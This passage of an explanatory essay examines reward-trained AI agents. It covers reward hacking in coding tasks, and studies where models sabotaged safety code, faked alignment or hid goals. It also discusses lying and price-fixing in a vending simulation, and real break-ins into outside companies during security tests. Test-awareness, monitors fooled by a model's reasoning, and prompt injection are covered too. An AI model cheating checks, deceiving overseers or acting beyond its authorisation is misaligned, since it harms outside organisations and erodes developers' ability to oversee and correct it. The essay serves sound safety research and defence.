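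Silver and Sutton could answer that a drugged user will complain and the reward will change again. They disagree with Byrnes most sharply here. If the agent's own reward includes user satisfaction, the agent gains by pressuring or manipulating the user into reporting satisfaction. In the two-level version, the agent isn't rewarded directly for satisfaction, but it may still have a reason to prevent complaints, because a complaint would change the reward it is working towards. Similarly, people refuse an addictive drug they expect to enjoy because they judge the plan by what they want now, and the drug would change what they want.

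The limit that human judgement places on agents also provides some protection, because raters who must approve a plan beforehand can reject one they don't understand. Byrnes points out that other researchers at DeepMind, where Silver worked, have studied MONA, a method meant to stop agents from pursuing long-term strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton see such strategies as the main attraction. Byrnes thinks both groups are right, because the same creativity makes an agent more capable and more dangerous.

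His objection applies less to today's language models, which learned most of their behaviour by imitating human text. He therefore accepts a model's friendly manner as some evidence that it really is friendly. The same manner would not be evidence of friendliness in an agent whose behaviour came almost entirely from rewards.

One reader of Byrnes's post argued that reward hacking would hold an agent's abilities back. An AI researcher that games its reward would write papers that look good but don't work, so companies would have to solve the problem before their agents became very powerful. Programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, could become superhuman because nobody can game the rules of chess. Byrnes replied that a person could hold a reward button and press it only when sure that a project had succeeded, for example when a billion dollars was in the bank. This could train a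 very capable agent that cared only about the button, and the arrangement would work until the agent could seize the button. His reply assumes that an agent can learn from very rare rewards, which text-game agents have found difficult, though Byrnes expects any truly general AI to manage it.

Another reader argued that an agent is too weak early in training to force praise out of anyone, so every attempt would bring a bad rating and the agent would learn not to try. Byrnes answered that good learners revisit early lessons. A chess program first learns not to lose its queen and later discovers when to sacrifice it. But his own example of the avoided drug suggests that some early lessons last, because an agent that avoids an action never finds out what it would gain from it. It isn't clear which comparison better fits a capable agent.

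A more practical suggestion was to keep possibly hostile agents under tight restrictions, reset their memories and have them do safety research. Byrnes doubts that people could distinguish research that solves the problem from research that merely convinces them it does. The reader thought checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. If that holds for safety research, the restrictions only need to work for a while.

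### How a model learns to cheat at programming

Programming is a good place to test this dispute because the reward is grounded in whether the model's code passes a set of tests when run. But code can pass the tests without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while bypassing or damaging the intended goal.

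Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the only test calls it with 2 and 5. The model earns a reward of 1 if its function compares the numbers, but also if it writes "if the numbers are 2 and 5, return 5" or ends the program with a signal for success before the test runs.

On a hard problem, cheating may be the only way for the model to earn a reward. If the model cheats successfully in one attempt out of a group of eight and fails honestly in the rest, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of about 2.65 and each honest failure about −0.38. A single successful cheat can therefore have a large effect on training, and the more often the model cheats, the more chances training has to reinforce it.

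*Steering RL Training* shows how quickly this happens. The experimenters rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems but left a loophole that let it overwrite the function that tested its answers. Nobody told the model to use the loophole, but it learned to in every run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and then cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation. The experimenters then compared remedies, such as a monitor that penalises suspicious answers or removes them from training.

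*Countdown-Code* (2026) finds that earlier training can create a tendency to cheat that reinforcement learning then amplifies, even in otherwise weak models, and that the cheating carries over to kinds of task the model has not seen.

A measured reward could also link a model's internal states to the wrong part of the world, which complicates the idea that grounded rewards make that link firmer. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training can give a state the function of tracking whatever made it useful. If only the test result matters, a state might come to track whether the tests pass instead of whether the code works, though nobody has shown that this happens.

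### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that a model which cheats at programming can become something worse than a nuisance to programmers.

MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes how the researchers took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it further on documents that included ways to cheat, such as ending a program before its tests ran. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks that had been used to train earlier Claude models, chosen because a model could cheat on them. Finally, they tested it for other kinds of misconduct.

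Misconduct rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own safety project, it sabotaged the code in 12% of trials, in ways that could make cheating harder to detect. They also asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were. Although no one had trained it to deceive, its reasoning in 50% of answers showed it pretending to share its developers' aims. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* gives an example in which the model's reasoning stated that its goal was to break into Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then answered that its goal was to help people.

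These percentages show that learning to cheat can change much more than how a model writes code. They don't estimate how often an ordinary Claude model misbehaves, because the researchers taught this model how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it.

Further training on human ratings helped only partly. According to The Decoder, the model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on programming tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide misconduct until something in the situation triggers it.

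The most effective remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists both permissive and forbidding prompts. A permissive one reads "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this helps developers find weaknesses. A forbidding one reads "Only dangerously misaligned AIs would ever use egregious reward hacks like these". In Anthropic's experiment, models with permission still cheated but showed far less of the other misconduct, while models given strict warnings showed the most. This is probably because people's writing associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model learns to act like a wrongdoer when it cheats against orders but not when it has permission. Anthropic now uses permissive prompts in training Claude,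 as a safeguard against cheating that it fails to detect.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to cheat ended up doing so nearly 100% of the time. Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct on a combined scale from 0 to 1. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

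The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with a permissive prompt scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat. Removing the loopholes from the tasks also prevented the increase in scores.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model a tolerant view of cheating before the reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended that view in arguments. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

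Permissive prompts may not always work either. Golechha and colleagues, who also repeated Anthropic's experiment, found no measurable benefit from them in the models they tested.

These experiments give some support to both sides of the dispute. Training on a measured signal produced misconduct that nobody had rewarded, including attempts to weaken the tools for detecting it, as Byrnes would expect. But people noticed and found corrections that worked, as Silver and Sutton would expect. Permissive prompts, however, probably work because the model has learned from text what cheating means to people, so an agent that learned mainly from its own experience might not respond to them.

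### What laboratories reported in 2026

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on its language model, describes agents that were supposed to repair software but downloaded the finished repair from the internet. One agent installed a published version of the program and read the answer in its source code. The developers removed leaked solutions and restricted network access, then had another agent look for remaining weaknesses, and repeated this until it could find no more. This is the kind of correction Byrnes describes, with an AI doing part of the work, and it can only remove tricks that the searching agent is able to find.

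Anthropic measured cheating in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview by setting tasks that no honest method could complete. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the report, gives these rates of cheating:

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, told not to cheat | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, told not to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
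| Using a computer screen | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and followed the instruction better. Opus 4.6 actually cheated more at computer use when told not to.

Opus 4.6 was also told to maximise profit in a simulated vending-machine business, and it earned much more than earlier models. According to *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, it did so partly by lying and fixing prices. It promised one customer a refund and then considered keeping the $3.50 because "every dollar counts". Silver and Sutton list profit as a possible grounded reward. In this simulation, profit was a goal set by instruction, not a training reward, but training on profit would have reinforced any behaviour that raised it.

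The latest models cheat less. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

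An outside comparison by the security company Gray Swan found larger differences between developers. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even the low rates matter for agents that work all day. An agent with 50 opportunities to cheat each day would cheat about twice a day at a rate of 4.1%, and about twice every five days at 0.8%.

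In the discussion of his post, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon fix this sort of dishonesty without new ideas. That now looks largely right for some companies, although it took over a year. The improvement is consistent with his larger argument, because he expects correction to keep working until an agent is capable enough to plan around it.

Two developments make the low rates less reassuring. Training for results can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a model that cheats only when it thinks nobody is checking could get the same score as one that never cheats. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

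According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026, Anthropic went beyond correction and paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models. The pause came after one of the models had tried to break into real systems during a security test.

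## When a trained agent acts in the real world

A robot can drop a thousand mugs in a simulated kitchen without breaking a real one. This makes simulators a cheap place to practise, but the robot won't learn that breaking mugs is bad unless a designer builds a penalty into the reward. Simulators also leave out details, so if every simulated mug is dry, the robot has no reason to learn that wet ones slip. Engineers often vary the simulator at random, for example by making mugs more or less slippery. This can make the real kitchen resemble one more variation, but only for properties the engineers thought of.

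Software agents face another difficulty. A simulated computer can look just like a real one, so the agent has to judge from its observations which of the two it is using. Whether the setting is real is then part of the hidden state, and Bayes's rule says how the agent's estimate should change:

odds of "real" afterwards = odds of "real" before × P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | simulated)

An agent that has nearly always practised in simulators might start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it is acting in the real world. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in a real setting as in a simulator, multiply those odds by 1,024 and make them about even. But if the agent attributes every realistic detail to a careful simulator designer, it treats each detail as equally likely in both settings, and no amount of evidence will change its estimate.

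### Four break-ins

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret text on another computer. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the connection was in fact open. The prompts also didn't say which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the security filters that Anthropic adds to its released versions. Anthropic describes the incidents in its September assessment:

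| Model | What it did | What it took the setting to be | How the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | A simulated internet | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's systems | A sealed copy of the internet, with targets for other contestants | It recognised a real company and stopped |
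| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a company with almost the same name as its fictional target and took user data | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of tokens |

In July, Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

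### How the models read the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 remarked that the software repository's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that publishing a harmful package on the real repository would not be okay, and then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one reason was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged scene. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

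Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing the computers' responses, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. The research model, which ran a long series of tests of whether the internet was real, interpreted 31% of its evidence as real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

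Part of these gaps may have an innocent explanation, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence looked real, and they hadn't read a prompt telling them that there was no internet access. A better test was to change the evidence in the record of the incident and let Mythos 5 continue from there. When the evidence was changed just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of attempts in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it kept acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of attempts either way. It gave up its original route only when the computer's output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of attempts.

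Anthropic also interrupted the replayed run to ask how likely it was that the target was real. Mythos 5 said 5%. When asked why it was going ahead in that case, it lowered its answer to 1 or 2% at most. But even a small probability should have stopped it. Suppose that capturing the flag is worth 1 and attacking a real organisation costs 100. If p is the probability that the target is real, the expected value of going ahead is

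(1 − p) − 100p,

which is negative whenever p is above about 1%. At 5% it is about −4.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it correctly identified its target as a real company in 89% of its answers, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part because the names matched and it could reach the company from the test network. Evidence that the business was real therefore made almost no difference in replays. Opus 4.7 acted against the company 67% of the time with that evidence and 69% without it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 always admitted that it had no permission.

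These models had a good deal of functional grounding, since they could predict how the systems would respond and could reach their goals in them. But commands that work on the real internet would also work on a faithful copy, so Mythos 5 couldn't tell from its success which one it was using. It failed at grounding in the ordinary sense, because its belief about where it was didn't follow the evidence. Opus 4.7 knew where it was but had no good evidence that it was allowed to be there.

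### Were the models only following what they had been told?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed a false statement in their instructions. Test designers often make their targets realistic, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the setting is real. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, similarly called Opus 4.6 "fundamentally confused" in CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*.

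Some of the models' behaviour fits this explanation. After Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, it tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work. The research model attacked outsiders only after its target had shut down. When Anthropic replayed that run with instructions for ending a broken task without a penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

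By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it had inferred too much about what the models believed from what they said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

For Mythos 5, the September account is more convincing. The false statement explains why the model started with the wrong belief, but not why it kept going after writing that the target might be real. If the model were simply obedient, it should also have obeyed a reminder to leave every other system alone. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, it took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access, so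 this kind of behaviour doesn't require a faulty connection.

The research model is harder to classify. It stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic conducted all these experiments on its own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

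Anthropic found no single cause in the training, but it did find that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was only simulated. In those episodes, the website was in fact simulated. Because much of a model's practice takes place in simulations, it may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

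Anthropic had also prepared some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It didn't use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that decision a mistake. A copy trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

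### Similar cases at other companies

Irregular also ran tests for Meta and Google. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark broke into an outside company's systems after the same kind of configuration error. Irregular emphasised that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated.

Google's case closely resembles Opus 4.7's because the fictional target again shared its name with a real business. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that in May a Gemini model entered three websites that it took to be part of its test. Google says the model stopped each time it realised it was in a real company's system. In The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Heather Adkins, a vice president at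 Google, says that "the model acted appropriately".

Gemini stopped, which was better than what Opus 4.7 did, but it had already entered the companies' systems. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems. But companies invite people to take part in a bug bounty, and these companies hadn't invited Gemini, which had mistaken them for part of its test. Several developers' models reached the internet because the developers shared a supplier, but that doesn't explain why some models stopped and others carried on.

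Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason was that the model had done no damage.

But access can be unauthorized even when it does little harm. Only a system's owner can decide who may use it, and being able to get in doesn't give an agent permission. An owner who isn't told about a break-in also can't check what the agent saw, warn the people affected, or fix the weakness before someone else finds it. Google itself learned of the break-ins from Irregular only in late July, about two months after they happened.

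### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5 took the real world for a test. Models can also recognise a real test, and if they then behave differently, the results are a poor guide to what they will do in use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 5% of real tasks. The error can go in either direction:

| How the model behaves | Misconduct when it suspects a test | Misconduct otherwise | Overall rate in tests | Overall rate in use |
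| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More careful when it thinks people are watching | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| More careless when it thinks nothing is real | 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 1.5% |

Anthropic saw signs of the careless pattern when it simulated the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic adds that its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

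In the table, a careless model is safer in use than in tests only because it suspects a test in just 5% of real tasks. If its reasoning leads it to believe that the real internet is simulated, it will act carelessly there too.

A model that behaves better when it recognises an evaluation will look safer than it is, and Anthropic warns that more capable models may do this. Good results therefore call for caution. For example, in simulated tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or leaving its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Meta also reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found more awareness of tests in Muse Spark than in any other model it had examined.

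Asking the model what it believes only partly solves the problem. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also tried to detect the model's doubts from its internal states. In 19% of the steps in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that they were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

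### Instructions hidden in observations

An agent also has to judge who wrote the instructions it reads. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page both as tokens in its input, so someone who controls the page can add instructions to the agent, for example to send them the user's files. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Such instructions can also appear in emails, documents and computer code, or on a printed sign in front of a robot's camera.

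Some of the instructions an agent comes across are worth following, so it can't protect itself by ignoring them all. A robot should obey a wet-floor sign, and Opus 4.7 behaved better when it read a notice forbidding access. A notice like that restricts what the agent may do, whereas a planted instruction is usually meant to give it a new goal or more freedom. A useful rule is therefore to let outside text make an agent more cautious but never give it new permissions. The drawback is that a false warning could stop an agent from doing useful work.

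Other agents can also leave text that suggests harmful actions. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a model with an impossible task could find a message board where other agents had described how to attack an outside company. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. The simulation tested whether models would act on a bad suggestion, which is easier to resist than an instruction disguised as part of the user's request.

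Disguised instructions remain a problem. In 2025, the security company Tenable found three flaws in Google's Gemini tools, including one in a browsing tool, that illustrated the risk. Google has since fixed them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta acknowledges that Muse Spark, like many of its competitors, is still vulnerable to such attacks when it works as an agent.

As with attempts to trick robots, even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. If one web page in a thousand contains a planted instruction and an agent obeys 2% of these instructions, the chance that it obeys at least one while reading 10,000 pages is about 18%. Developers can lower the rate by marking outside text as untrusted, training models not to follow instructions in it, and filtering out suspicious passages. They can also limit the damage by keeping an agent that reads unknown pages away from private data,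 or by making it ask before it sends anything.

### Limiting what an agent can do

For security tests, the most direct protection is to make sure the sandbox is closed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now expects outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It also expects them to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere.

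Anthropic also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which applies whether or not a connection is open. If testers instead write "You do not have internet access" and someone leaves a connection open, the statement is false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

Isolation doesn't help when an agent's job requires the internet, so Anthropic has built monitors that can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. A monitor needs to look at what the agent does as well as what it writes. A monitor that reviewed records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the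 harm it was doing, so removing the reasoning doesn't always help.

Developers can also make an agent's actions easier to undo. For example, the agent can edit a copy of a database, or move files to a folder that someone empties a month later. When Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account on a live system, a similar delay would have made the deletion reversible. But if an agent reads a stranger's messages and its operators see them, no one can undo that, so developers need to limit access to private data in advance.

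A person can approve each action that can't be undone before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode that screens actions and asks the user after refusing three in a row. Anthropic estimates that this screen would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during the attack, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. Some of Anthropic's human reviewers also made mistakes, dismissing correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless actions a day will probably miss some harmful ones, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions with serious consequences.

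Developers can give an agent access to the real world in stages. It might at first only read data, then change a few test accounts, and get wider access once it has a good record. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore suggest a failure rate below 1% at the next stage, provided the agent behaves the same way there.

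Trials can easily miss rare failures. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of finding no break-ins. Each stage therefore has to keep the damage tolerable if the agent fails in a way that no earlier stage revealed.
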